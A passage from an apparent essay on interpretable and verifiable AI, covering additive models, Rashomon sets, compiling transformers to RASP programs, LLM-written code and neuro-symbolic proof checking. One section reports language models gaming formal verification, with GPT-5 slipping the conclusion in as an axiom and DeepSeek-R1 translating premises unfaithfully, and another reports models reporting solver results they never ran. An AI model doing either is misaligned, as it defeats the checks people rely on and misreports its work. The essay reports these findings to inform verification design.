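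Curved models seem to recover much of what linear ones lose. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. In regression, explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, ranked highest, and linear models ranked near the bottom. In classification, explainable boosting machines had only a slight edge, and the results of most other methods overlapped. Methods with the strongest emphasis on small models took much longer to train. The study did not include a black box for comparison, but it cites earlier work on additive models as strong evidence against a necessary trade-off between accuracy and readability.

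*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes additive models as competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets, but worse when the outcome depends on many features acting together. This limitation applies even to additive models that use curves.

Rudin's claim still looks plausible for small, noisy problems like predicting recidivism, but it has become harder to defend for tabular data in general since 2018 because black boxes have improved. Builders can't tell from a leaderboard whether the claim holds for their problem, so they should run a strong black box on their own data and see how much better it does. If the difference is half a percentage point, there is little reason to give up a traceable model.

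### Many models fit equally well

Rudin offers a technical reason to expect that accurate simple models exist. For most datasets, many different models predict about equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. The Rashomon set is the set of models whose performance is close to the best. If that set is large and varied, Rudin argues, it probably contains at least one model simple enough to read.

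She presents this as a theory, but there is some evidence that these sets are large. Babbar and colleagues looked for trees whose objective was within 0.01 of the best, with λ at 0.02. They found 27 for recidivism data, at least 370 for bike rentals, and at least 528 for home-equity loans. The argument also depends on how well the best model performs. If foundation models raise that performance, fewer simple models will come close to it.

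The same effect makes the reasons in any one trace partly arbitrary. In the loan example with λ at 0.01, two trees tie for best. One splits on late payments first and the other on debt. Both predict default only for applicants with both late payments and high debt, so their predictions are always the same. But for an applicant with neither, the first tree's trace is "no late payments, therefore will repay" and the second's is "low debt, therefore will repay". Both traces are faithful, but they would give the applicant different ideas of what counted in her favour.

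Trees in a Rashomon set can also give different predictions for the same person, which is more serious. A loan applicant rejected under one tree might have been approved under another that is just as accurate. A small change in the training data can be enough to replace one tree with the other. Critics call this instability a defect of decision trees. Rudin considers it an advantage, because an expert can choose whichever of the equally accurate models makes the most sense. She also notes that linear models are unstable in the same way when features are correlated.

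She is right that it gives builders a choice. It's less of an advantage for the rejected applicant, who gets a complete account of how the model decided but no good reason why the bank used that model. Builders can at least check how many of the near-optimal trees agree on each case, and send the cases where they disagree to a person. Analyzing the whole set of trees has become much faster. On the bike data, Babbar and colleagues took 194 seconds to calculate which features matter across the set, down from 14,330.

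### The pneumonia and asthma case

A readable model can also expose a pattern that nobody should act on. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One method produced readable rules, including one that said patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

The pattern was real because hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that kept those patients alive. The researchers decided not to use the most accurate model, a neural network, on patients because it had probably learned the same pattern, and they couldn't tell what else it had learned.

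Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the data in 2015 with an additive model with interactions. It learned the asthma pattern too, but as a separate term that the researchers could see and remove. Removing the term is safer than deleting the asthma column and retraining, because the retrained model could learn the same pattern from other columns correlated with asthma.

This case is the best answer to London's objection. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem, because the pattern held for them too. The model's predictions were accurate as long as asthma patients got intensive care, and would have been dangerous only if doctors had acted on them.

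Readers can still miss such a pattern, as people in the experiments described earlier often missed visible faults. *FlagGAM* (2026), which introduces another rule-based additive model, warns that the model's rules may reflect bias, measurement artefacts or the way the data was sampled.

People can also misread a rule because of what a column is called. A project at Tampere University published a three-rule tumour classifier with a self-reported accuracy of 96.4%, compared with 97% for two black-box models. One rule flags a tumour if "uniformity of cell size" is 3.5 or more, which the project's website explains as "highly uniform cell size". In that dataset, higher values mean more abnormal cells, so the explanation is backwards. The website explains the equivalent column for cell shape correctly.

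### Inputs without meaningful features

All of these models depend on meaningful input columns. An image rule such as "if pixel 40,112 is brighter than 0.6, predict cat" would be easy to read but useless, because moving the cat slightly would change that pixel's brightness. Rudin accepts that sparsity makes no sense for pixels and that interpretability needs a different definition for images.

Raw text has the same problem. The simplest way to turn it into a table is to count words, but "Ann is Bob's mother" and "Bob is Ann's mother" contain the same words. No tree or score could answer the kinship system's questions from the counts alone. Adding columns for pairs of neighbouring words would separate these two sentences, but the table would grow quickly, and the method would fail when a sentence was reworded.

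Builders can instead use a neural network to turn the text or image into numbers and train a small tree on those. One of the tree's rules might be "if component 212 is above 0.4, predict fraud". A reader can follow that rule but learns nothing from it, because nobody knows what component 212 stands for. Some ordinary tables have the same problem, such as raw sensor readings or data whose owner has removed the column names.

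## Systems that are, or can be turned into, readable programs

Trees and scores work well on tables, but many tasks, such as sorting a list or checking that the brackets in a formula match, depend on the order of the input. A short program does either job easily, and its trace is the record of its execution. A person can use a debugger, a tool for finding mistakes in code, to pause the program at any line and look at the value of every variable.

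The hard part is getting a program for a task that nobody has programmed before. Builders can train a neural network under restrictions that let them convert it to code, or they can ask a language model to write the code. The conversion methods build on earlier research on turning code into networks.

### From code to network

In 2021, Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav designed RASP, a small programming language in which every operation corresponds to one a transformer can perform. Its variables are whole sequences. The built-in variable `tokens` holds the input, and `indices` holds the position of each token. Elementwise operations, such as multiplying every index by three, treat each position separately, as the feed-forward part of a transformer layer does. A program moves information between positions with `select`, which marks the positions that meet a condition, and `aggregate`,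 which averages the values at those positions. Together, they correspond to one attention head.

The following program computes, at each position, what share of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x  = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac  = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

For the input "xacx", it gives:

| Token | `is_x` | Positions averaged | `frac` |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
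| a | 0 | 1 and 2 | 1/2 |
| c | 0 | 1 to 3 | 1/3 |
| x | 1 | 1 to 4 | 1/2 |

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns such programs into the weights of a transformer. It first represents the program as a graph of operations and works out every value each variable could take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the input length are limited. It then turns each elementwise operation into a feed-forward block and each pair of `select` and `aggregate` into an attention head. It arranges these parts in layers so that each result is computed before another part uses it, reserves separate slots in the residual stream for each variable, and computes the weights. For the program above, the residual stream has 14 numbers at each position. Twelve encode the input, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac`, so anyone can watch the table's columns fill in as the network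 runs.

There is little reason to deploy a compiled network, because whoever wrote the program could run the program itself. Researchers mainly use these networks to test interpretability tools against known answers. Lindner and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will ever compile a full language model with Tracr. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) added loops to the approach with a new language and compiler, but a person still has to write the program.

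Lindner and colleagues also found that compressing a compiled network can make its labels wrong. Separate slots are wasteful, so they trained a projection that squeezes the residual stream into fewer numbers. The program above worked about as well with 6 numbers as with 14. They then compressed a sorting program, which counts how many tokens are smaller than each token, stores the count as `target_pos`, and moves the token to that position. The compressed network still sorted almost perfectly, but its layers' outputs had an average similarity of only about 0.8 to the original's, where 1 would mean a match. The original network marked the target position by putting a 1 in one of several slots, but the compressed one seemed to store it as a single number. Somebody who relied on the compiler's labels would therefore misread how the compressed network sorts.

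### Networks that convert to Python

An ordinary transformer mixes many variables together in the same numbers, so there is no simple way to turn it into a RASP program. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, got around this by restricting the network before training it:

- Every variable has its own slots in the residual stream. Each part of the network reads a fixed set of variables and writes its result to new slots, so it can't overwrite earlier results.
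- Most attention heads look at exactly one position. Such a head learns a table that pairs each value of one variable with a value of another, and it goes to the nearest position that matches. If nothing matches, it goes to the first token. Other heads count matches.
- Each feed-forward block reads two variables and acts as a lookup table, which the researchers can print by trying every combination of inputs.

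These restrictions make training difficult because neural networks normally learn through many tiny changes to their weights, and no tiny change takes a head from reading one variable to reading another. Friedman and colleagues therefore gave every option a probability and trained the probabilities. Early in training, a head used a random blend of the options. A setting called the temperature then fell from 3.0 to 0.01, which made each blend increasingly like a single option. After training, they kept the most probable option for each choice and converted the network to a Python program that computes the same function.

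On a toy task, the resulting program is easy to read. The input alternates letters and numbers and ends with a letter, and the network has to give the number that followed that letter earlier. For example, "a1b2b2a" should give 1. The first head copies the previous token to each position, which attaches "a" to the 1. The second head takes the final "a", finds the position with an "a" attached, and returns the 1 from there. The program got every test case right.

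Friedman and colleagues then tested their models on seven algorithmic tasks, with inputs of at most 16 tokens for the two bracket tasks and 8 for the others. Accuracy was above 99% on five tasks. It was 98.40% on the double histogram, which involves counting how many distinct tokens occur equally often, and 75.69% on listing tokens by frequency. These figures are shares of correct tokens, so the share of fully correct sequences could be lower. Ordinary transformers did better on most tasks. When sequences were longer and vocabularies larger, their lead exceeded 50 percentage points in the hardest setting.

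They also trained programs on real text. On finding names of people, places and organisations in news stories, a program scored an F1 of 76.1, against 70.5 for an ordinary transformer. Programs were also competitive with ordinary transformers at classifying sentences, but a method that only counts words often came close. On film reviews, word counting was right 77.8% of the time and the program 77.9%. The ordinary transformers were also small models that started from ready-made word vectors, so these results are very weak evidence that such programs can compete with modern language models on text.

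The programs are also long. Those for the algorithmic tasks had 160 to 892 lines, even after the researchers removed redundant code. One program of about 300 lines sorts short sequences using a collection of rules of thumb. For instance, at early positions one head checks for a 1, and finding it makes 1 a more likely output there. A final weighted sum combines such clues. By contrast, a person can write a four-line RASP program that sorts lists with no duplicate numbers.

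### Good programs that training can't find

A network that can represent a good program may still fail to learn it. Friedman and colleagues showed this with string reversal, which a two-layer network with one attention head per layer can solve at any length. The first head finds the length, the feed-forward block subtracts the current position from it, and the second head copies the token at the resulting position.

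On strings of up to 16 tokens, training from a random starting point produced programs that got only about 24% of tokens right. The researchers then set most of this solution by hand, including everything about the two heads, and left the subtraction to training. Accuracy rose to 99.9% in two runs and 80.8% in a third. When they set the same parts except for the variables the second head should read, accuracy fell to between 13.7% and 20.2%, so learning which variables to read is apparently much harder than learning the subtraction.

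Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025), in *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, made three changes. As training goes on, their method shifts to a form of sampling that can set an unlikely option's probability to exactly zero. Heads can blend all-or-nothing matches with graded scores, depending on how uncertain the match is. Counting heads also receive information about position. The table compares the results with the original accuracies and with a rerun of the older method:

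| Task | Original accuracy (%) | Rerun (%) | Adaptive (%) | Lines of code, rerun and adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a string | 99.79 | 99.74 | 99.99 | 859, 779 |
| Histogram | 100.0 | 99.94 | 99.95 | 199, 189 |
| Double histogram | 98.40 | 66.78 | 91.81 | 586, 513 |
| Sort | 99.83 | 99.98 | 99.86 | 945, 895 |
| List tokens by frequency | 75.69 | 76.44 | 80.80 | 1,334, 894 |
| Brackets of one type | 99.30 | 99.69 | 99.93 | 1,297, 1,086 |
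| Brackets of two types | 99.09 | 97.98 | 98.14 | 1,316, 1,065 |

On the double histogram, the score rose from 66.78% in a rerun of the older method to 91.81%, but the original paper had reported 98.40% with the older method. The rerun may have used a less suitable configuration or been unlucky. Apart from that result, the main benefits are a gain of about four percentage points on listing tokens by frequency and programs that are 5% to 33% shorter. The program for sorting eight tokens is still very long, at 895 lines.

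### Fitting a program to a network

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, get much shorter programs by giving up exact conversion. Their network, the Discrete Transformer, keeps plain numbers in its residual stream. Each attention head copies one number from some position, and each feed-forward network combines two numbers into one. After training, the researchers infer what each part does from its behaviour. They test whether a head always copies from a fixed distance back or picks the largest or smallest recent value, and they use symbolic regression to find a formula for each feed-forward network. They then assemble the results into a Python program, working backwards from the output.

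One task is to output 1 if exactly one of the last two bits is 1, and 0 otherwise. If *a* is the current bit and *b* the previous one, the extracted program amounts to:

*v* = 3.57 × (*a* − 0.41) × (*b* − 0.41) − 0.61

output = −0.56*v* + 0.17*a* + 0.17*b*

Few people would recognise the task from these lines. Multiplying them out and rounding gives *a* + *b* − 2*ab*, which is easy to check. It is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they are the same.

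The extracted programs were perfectly accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. Accuracy on the other four ranged from 99% down to 2%, with the lowest on a physics task called "magnetic". An earlier method called MIPS, which extracts programs from recurrent networks, was perfect on 21 of the 24. But MIPS can't handle tasks with continuous values, and the Discrete Transformer had small errors on five of those. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules their formula search couldn't express, so the success rate would probably be lower on a broader set.

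Excess length and difficult training both had partial remedies. When a network had more parts than it needed, several parts learned the same job, and the programs for three tasks grew to 78, 85 and 96 lines. A small penalty on the output weights cut these to 22, 42 and 34. Lowering the temperature more slowly helped oversized networks reach a good solution. However, these results come from sequences of about ten values. Tasks that combine information from a whole sequence may need more layers as the sequence gets longer.

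More than one program can fit the same data, just as several decision trees can tie for best. On a task about a spring, the network usually learned to compute each output as *y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ − *y*ₜ₋₂ + *x*ₜ, where *x* is the input. When the researchers hid the last two outputs, it learned *y*ₜ = −*y*ₜ₋₃ + *x*ₜ + *x*ₜ₋₁ instead. The second formula follows from the first by substitution, so the outputs agree, but the two traces show the same answer being computed from different past values.

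In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) start from small transformers that were not restricted in advance. They prove that a program in a dialect of RASP can reproduce such a network exactly if a fixed linear operation can replace each step that rescales the residual stream. This program needs a variable for every path through the network, so its size grows exponentially with the number of layers. The researchers then remove parts that make little difference to the output and try to replace the remaining tables of learned numbers with standard operations, such as "select the previous position".

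This often worked for networks that could handle longer inputs than they had seen in training. One of the recovered programs checks brackets by counting them, as a person might. It didn't work for networks that failed on longer inputs, which suggests that those networks had not learned a simple general procedure. A failed extraction therefore gives builders a reason to distrust the network as well as the extraction method.

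Huang and colleagues call a program faithful if its predictions match the network's on at least 90% of inputs. That is a reasonable standard for research on how networks work, but much too low for a trace. If builders keep using the network and publish the program as its explanation, the two may disagree on up to one input in ten. Builders can avoid this by running the program instead of the network. The trace is then exact, and any difference from the network matters only if it makes the answers worse, which ordinary tests can measure.

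A compromise is to put program steps inside a transformer. *Emergent Discrete Controller Modules for Symbolic Planning in Transformers* (Rafiuddin and Khan, 2026) adds modules that choose among operations such as ADD, COMPARE and BRANCH and store their results in registers. A log of those operations would be readable, but it would leave out what the surrounding transformer layers compute.

### Code written by a language model

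Builders can skip the extraction by having a language model write ordinary code, which people then review and test. Only the code runs once the system is in service, so people can trace each answer even though they can't trace how the model came up with the code. This is a major advantage over chain of thought, because the program does exactly what its lines specify even if the model describes it wrongly.

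An approach called constructability would extend this to much larger systems. Its advocates propose that language models build an AI system piece by piece in plain code, with small specialised neural networks where code alone doesn't suffice. People and automated checks would review each addition or correction separately before accepting it. A household robot, for example, might have one function for washing dishes and another for walking the dog, and reviewers would remove any dangerous skill before the robot ran. In an earlier system called Voyager, a language model writes small programs to act in the video game Minecraft, but it writes them while playing, so nobody reviews the complete code first.

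The main question is how many tasks plain code can handle. Supporters point to the chess engine Stockfish, which was already stronger than any human before it adopted a neural network in 2020. Its developers improved it by more than 700 Elo points while keeping the code about the same length. However, Stockfish examines so many positions to choose a move that nobody could read the full trace, even though its code may be readable.

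Image recognition looks less promising. The advocates' prototype recognised a type of flower by combining small networks for parts such as petals. It was right on 76% of a balanced set of pictures, compared with 92% for a single network they trained in the usual way. They concede that their case for the approach's safety is weaker than their case for its feasibility, and they would run the powerful code-writing model in a confined environment.

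### Faults in readable code

Readable code can still do something its readers don't expect. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers compete to write code that looks innocent but misbehaves. The best entries make the malicious part look like an honest mistake, so a reviewer can't rule out malice without ruling out mistakes too. A language model can also make such mistakes without intending harm.

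Suppose the builders of the kinship system ask a language model for a function that decides whether two people are siblings, and it writes:

```
def siblings(a, b):
    return a != b and mother_of(a) == mother_of(b)
```

Half-siblings with the same mother pass this test, although the specification allows only full siblings. A worse fault is that `mother_of` may return the same empty value for both people if the text mentions neither person's mother. The function would then classify two strangers as siblings, and the trace would accurately record that it had compared their mothers and found them equal.

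One response is to restrict how the model may write code. Standards for C programs at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory require every loop that is supposed to end to have a limit a checking tool can confirm. They also ban recursion, in which a function calls itself, and reserving new memory after a program has started up. Rules like these matter because tools can check a great deal about code with a simple enough structure, though no tool can find every bug in arbitrary code. The rules also limit the length of the trace, as the eight-step maximum does in the kinship system.

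But none of those rules would catch either fault in `siblings`, which has no loops, recursion or memory management. A ban on comparing empty values would catch the fault involving strangers, but no style rule could catch the one involving half-siblings, because it is a mistake about what a word means.

A restricted language also makes proofs easier. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues check programs written in C-RASP, a simple relative of RASP, using model checkers, which are tools for proving that a property holds in every case. They also learn such programs from examples by local search, which means making small changes to a program and keeping the ones that help. This could avoid some of the trouble with gradient-based training. A proof still covers only the stated property, so if the builders state that siblings must share a mother, the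 faulty function may pass.

Tests have the same weakness, but builders can make them very thorough on a narrow task. The database SQLite has about 590 lines of tests for every line of code. In the kinship system, there are only 12 × 12 = 144 ways to link three people with two of the allowed relation words, so the builders could work out every correct result by hand and compare it with the program's. With five relation words, there are 248,832 combinations. A computer can run them all quickly, but nobody would work out the results by hand, so the builders would need a second, independently written program to compare against, and both programs might contain the same mistake.

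### Names that mislead

A reader who trusts the name `siblings` has little reason to check the code it labels, so faults in that code are harder to see. Language models write fluent names and comments, so this problem is likely to be common in their code.

Programs extracted from networks have the opposite problem, since many of their variables have no meaningful name. In the program that finds names in news stories, a variable called `Var3` sorts words into groups. One group includes "at", "In", "Saturday" and "match", and the program is more likely to label a word as a place if the previous word belongs to that group. Naming the group "prepositions" would make the trace easier to read but less accurate, because the name doesn't describe "Saturday" or "match".

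Reviewers can check for misleading names by replacing each one with a neutral label and asking someone who hasn't seen the original to describe what the code does. For the sibling function, a careful reader should answer "checks whether two different people have the same mother". The builders can then see that this isn't what they asked for.

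## Translating questions into derivations a machine can check

A program can only process input in a form it was written for, but people ask most questions in ordinary language. One solution is to have a neural network, usually a language model, translate the text into symbols. A conventional program then derives the answer from those symbols. This program may be a logic engine, which applies rules to facts, or a solver, which looks for values that satisfy a set of conditions. Researchers call such combinations neuro-symbolic.

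The symbolic half is much older than the neural half. In 1984, Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project in which people wrote down everyday knowledge as facts and rules so that an engine could draw conclusions from them. The conclusions were traceable, but people had to do most of the translation by hand. In 2023, systems such as Faithful Chain-of-Thought and Logic-LM used language models for this translation. In Faithful Chain-of-Thought, a model rewrites the question partly as code, which an interpreter or solver then runs. In Logic-LM, a model writes logical formulas and uses a solver's error messages to correct them.

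### The kinship system at work

Suppose someone gives the invented kinship system the text "Ann is Ben's mother. Ben is Cara's brother" and asks how Ann is related to Cara. The system answers in five stages:

| Stage | What it produces | Is it traced? |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The two sentences and the question | Yes, the system stores them word for word |
| Symbols | *mother(Ann, Ben)* and *brother(Ben, Cara)* | Only the result, because a language model does the translation |
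| Rule applications | *mother(Ann, Cara)* | Yes, with the rule and the facts it used |
| Checked derivation | "Valid" or the number of the faulty step | Yes, anyone can run the checker again |
| Answer | "Ann is Cara's mother" | Yes, a fixed template turns the last fact into English |

The rule in the third stage is:

*mother(x, y)* and *brother(y, z)* → *mother(x, z)*

The engine looks for people who fit the left side. Ann, Ben and Cara fit as *x*, *y* and *z*, so it adds the fact on the right. It keeps applying rules until it has a relation between the two people in the question or has nothing left to add, in which case the system refuses. The trace shown to the user has three lines:

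1. *mother(Ann, Ben)*, from "Ann is Ben's mother".
2. *brother(Ben, Cara)*, from "Ben is Cara's brother".
3. *mother(Ann, Cara)*, from lines 1 and 2 by the rule for a brother's mother.

The checker is a separate, much simpler program that doesn't search for anything. For each derived line, it confirms that the rule is on the published list, that the cited lines come earlier, and that the names match. It would reject *mother(Cara, Ann)* as line 3.

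The system can do all of this correctly and still give a false answer, because the rule is false for half-siblings. If Ben and Cara have the same father but different mothers, the engine applies the rule correctly, the checker accepts the derivation, and the system outputs the false answer that Ann is Cara's mother.

Limiting "brother" to full brothers, as the specification does, makes the rule true but moves the mistake to line 2, because most people would still call Ben a brother of Cara. The builders can fairly say that the text is outside the declared domain, but nothing in it would make the system refuse. A better remedy is to print the assumption next to the answer, since the reader may know whether it is true: "This assumes that Ben and Cara have the same two parents."

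### What a proof checker guarantees

Mathematicians use the same division between finding a derivation and checking it. Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people or AI systems write proofs for a computer to check. The part that makes the final decision, called the kernel, is small compared with the rest of the software. The kinship derivation looks like this in Lean:

```
axiom Person : Type
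axiom Ann : Person
axiom Ben : Person
axiom Cara : Person
axiom Mother : Person → Person → Prop
axiom Brother : Person → Person → Prop

axiom f1 : Mother Ann Ben
axiom f2 : Brother Ben Cara
axiom r1 : ∀ x y z : Person,
  Mother x y → Brother y z → Mother x z

theorem answer : Mother Ann Cara :=
  r1 Ann Ben Cara f1 f2
```

The first six lines introduce the people and the relations. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, so `f1` and `f2` are the facts from the text and `r1` is the rule. The last line is the proof, which applies the rule to Ann, Ben and Cara and supplies the two facts. If `f1` and `f2` were swapped, the kernel would reject the proof, because the rule takes a fact about a mother first.

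This allows an unreliable system to produce reliable proofs. A language model can make a hundred bad attempts, and the kernel will reject them all. To trust the result, people need to trust the kernel, which is far easier to examine than a language model.

However, the kernel only guarantees that the theorem follows from the axioms. If a model adds the line `axiom h : Mother Ann Cara` and gives `h` as the proof, Lean accepts it. Lean can list the axioms a proof relies on, so a program could compare that list with the kinship system's published rules and the translated facts. This would catch an invented axiom but not a mistranslated fact.

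### Valid proofs of the wrong question

A translator can replace "all" with "some", drop a "not", reverse an "if", leave out a premise or put the arguments of a relation in the wrong order, as in *mother(Ben, Ann)*. After any of these mistakes, the engine may produce a valid derivation that answers a different question.

In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested whether language models exploit this gap. They had two models from 2025, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, translate 303 logic problems into Lean and solve them. Each problem has a few premises and a conclusion, and the model has to decide whether the conclusion is true, false or, in many of the problems, uncertain. When a single model wrote the translation and the proof together, it rarely cheated. If it couldn't find a proof, it usually reported that, even when the prompt hinted that a literal translation might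 not be enough. When the models could choose their answer freely, 94–98% of their "true" and "false" verdicts were correct.

The researchers then split the job into two stages. The model first wrote the axioms, and was then given them and told to prove the theorem without changing them. GPT-5 nevertheless added axioms in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases the researchers analysed, it added the conclusion as an axiom. Added axioms are easy to detect by comparing the two stages, and easy to prevent if a program inserts the original axioms into the proof.

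DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the axioms in the second stage. Its mistakes were already in the translation, where they are harder to find. In one problem, a premise states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. A proper proof has to link Tokyo to the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 instead translated both sentences into the same formula, which made the proof trivial. Its answer, "true", was correct, and a language model that Kim and colleagues used to look for unfaithful translations missed the error.

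Models have even more room to invent content when they translate contracts and other legal texts. *Know Your Limits* (2026) reports that models translating legal texts added assumptions about harm that had no basis in the source. Some models also reported a solver's result without running the solver, and the code gave a different result when the researchers ran it. A traceable system should therefore run the solver itself and take the answer from the solver's output.

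People also mistranslate problems. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found wrong statements in a set of competition problems used to test AI systems that write Lean proofs. Some were so simplified that they were much easier to prove than the original problems, yet a system that proved them got full credit.

### How often translations are wrong

*Draft-and-Prune* (2026) distinguishes translations that fail to run from those that run but mean the wrong thing. A failure to run is mostly harmless if the system can refuse to answer. A translation with the wrong meaning can produce a wrong answer with a convincing trace, although sometimes it only prevents an answer. For example, *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) points out that if a model writes *like* in one formula and *likes* in another, the solver treats them as unrelated and may fail to connect two premises.

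Measured error rates vary widely. In *Know Your Limits*, the best model, a version of Claude, wrote faulty solver code in about 25.5% of cases, but most of these faults were type or syntax errors, which a solver would usually reject. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) measured errors of meaning as well. Three small open models produced 3,000 translations of long English sentences into logic. Of these, 692 (23.1%) matched the reference translation, 1,020 were well-formed but didn't match it, and 1,288 were malformed. On three easier benchmarks, 66.1% to 73.6% of translations matched.

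Those models are far weaker than the best models now available. Clark and Katz chose them because they were cheap to run. They wanted to compare ways of catching errors, not to find the best translator. A mismatch with the reference also isn't always an error. "Every student read a book" can mean that they all read the same book or that each read a different one, and a reference usually contains only one of these readings. Builders should therefore measure their own translator's error rate on their own sentences.

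Even a low error rate matters when an answer needs several sentences. Suppose the kinship system translates each sentence correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent. If an answer needs five sentences, the chance that all five are correct is 0.98⁵, or 90.4%. Real errors may not be independent, in which case the chance could range from 90%, if two errors never occurred in the same text, to 98%, if errors always occurred together. To get all five sentences right 99% of the time with independent errors, the system would need about 99.8% accuracy on each.

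A translation error doesn't always change the answer. If the translator reads "Ben is Cara's brother" as *sister(Ben, Cara)*, a similar rule still gives the right answer, *mother(Ann, Cara)*, but the trace is wrong. If it reads the first sentence as *mother(Ben, Ann)*, the system gives no answer, because Ann would then be Cara's niece or nephew, and neither word is on its list.

### Checking the translation

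Asking another language model whether the translation is right works badly. Clark and Katz made 1,000 correct translations and 1,000 with one planted error, such as a reversed "if". The best of the small models they used as judges accepted 98.8% of the correct translations but rejected only 49.9% of the faulty ones. Translating the formula back into English and comparing it with the original didn't solve the problem, and most methods of this kind rejected nearly everything.

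FOL-Proof instead uses a grammar of English that linguists wrote by hand. It works in four steps:

1. The grammar produces the possible analyses of a sentence.
2. A fixed procedure turns each analysis into one or more logical formulas, so that an ambiguous sentence keeps all its supported readings.
3. A solver looks for a situation in which the language model's formula is true and the grammar's formula is false, or the other way round. If no such situation can exist, the two mean the same.
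4. The system certifies the translation if it matches any reading. It rejects the translation only if it has checked every reading it can handle, and otherwise abstains.

FOL-Proof made no mistakes on the same 2,000 translations. Clark and Katz then let a logic engine answer a question only if FOL-Proof had certified every sentence. All the answers were correct on three benchmarks, but the engine answered only 25.5%, 70.2% and 56.7% of the questions. On the benchmark with the lowest rate, the engine could have answered about 90% of questions by accepting the first translation that ran, but only 85.2% of those answers would have been correct.

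The result is impressive and the trade is often worth making, but the benchmarks use simple, regular sentences, and the researchers adapted part of the system to each benchmark with help from a language model. A reading can also be grammatically possible without being what people mean. For example, FOL-Proof certified translations of sentences like "Some cat is not friendly" as "No cat is friendly".

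The kinship system could do something similar more simply. A few lines of ordinary code can translate sentences of the exact form "Ann is Ben's mother", so these don't need the language model. The model is useful for freer sentences, such as "Ben, whose mother is Ann, has a sister called Cara", but an independent check is also hardest to write for those.

### VeryTrace: executing some steps and judging the rest

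Many questions don't fit a short list of rules. Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026), in *VeryTrace*, let a language model reason in its own words and then convert its chain of thought into steps that a program can partly check. Before the conversion, a language model that sees only the question lists the starting facts, assumptions and constraints. It doesn't see the chain of thought because it might otherwise leave out a constraint that the reasoning violates. Each converted step has one of four types:

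| Type | What the step does | How the system checks it |
|---|---|---|
| ASSUME | Brings in a premise | A language model judges whether the premise fits the question |
| COMPUTE | Assigns a value, such as *x* = 2 × 15 | A program evaluates the expression and compares the result |
| DEDUCE | Draws a conclusion by a named pattern, such as "if A then B; A; therefore B" | A language model judges whether the conclusion follows |
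| CONCLUDE | Gives the final answer | A language model judges whether it follows from the earlier steps |

A program also confirms that every step relies only on earlier ones. After each step, it tests the constraints written as formulas, such as a rule that a robot never enters a forbidden square. A language model judges the constraints that nobody could write as formulas. If a check fails, the original model receives the failed step and the reason it failed, then tries again.

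The results below are for Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, an open model that also did the converting and judging. In Chain-of-Verification, a competing method, the model writes questions to check its own answer. CLUTRR is a benchmark of short stories with questions about how two characters are related.

| | Competition maths | Robot planning | CLUTRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without checks (%) | 83.33 | 60.33 | 36.00 |
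| Accuracy with Chain-of-Verification (%) | 86.67 | 70.00 | 70.33 |
| Accuracy with VeryTrace (%) | 90.00 | 89.33 | 70.00 |
| COMPUTE checks done by a program (%) | 80.7 | 62.3–71.2 | 2.8 |
| Constraint checks done by a program (%) | 10.8 | 35.6–43.3 | 0.8 |

The gain in planning is large, but the gain in maths over using no checks is only two problems out of 30. On CLUTRR, VeryTrace did no better than its competitor. The paper lists the test size as 1,048 questions, but all the CLUTRR accuracies in its main comparison correspond to whole numbers out of 300. If 300 questions were used, the two methods differ by one question.

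Programs carried out almost none of the CLUTRR checks, because VeryTrace has no rules about families. It represents "Ann is Cara's mother" as a DEDUCE step and uses a language model to check whether the step follows. The kinship system's checker checks the same step by looking up a rule. VeryTrace can handle many kinds of question without new rules, but for kinship, writing the rules gives a much stronger guarantee.

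The mechanical checks seem to help where they apply. When Zhong and colleagues replaced them all with a language model's judgements, accuracy fell from 90% to 83.3% in maths and from 82% to 77% on the largest planning tasks. On a separate set of worked solutions to school maths problems, the complete checker still accepted 9.7% of the faulty ones and rejected 11.4% of the correct ones.

VeryTrace also isn't interpretable by construction. The language model produces the answer, and the typed trace translates the text the model wrote. A trace that passes shows that a plausible argument for the answer exists, not that the model used it to reach the answer. If no trace passes within the allowed number of attempts (five in these experiments), the system returns its latest answer anyway, whereas a system that guarantees a valid trace would have to refuse to answer.

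### TRUE: recovering the answer from the steps alone

Another way to test whether a set of steps contains the whole solution is to see if the steps lead to the answer when the question is hidden. In *TRUE*, Yang (2026) asks a language model to write its reasoning as instructions, without intermediate results or the final answer. A separate executor receives the instructions but not the question. A second language model interprets each instruction, and ordinary programs do the arithmetic and match rules. Yang calls the explanation trustworthy if the executor gets the correct answer.

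Yang measured how many of the model's correct answers the executor could recover, using 200 questions from each of six benchmarks. The share, averaged over four ways of prompting GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, was 98.1% for school maths, 95.4% for competition maths and 94.9% for questions about what a piece of code does, but only 38.5% for questions that require combining facts from several documents. The executor can't carry out an instruction such as "find out who directed the film" because it can't look up the answer.

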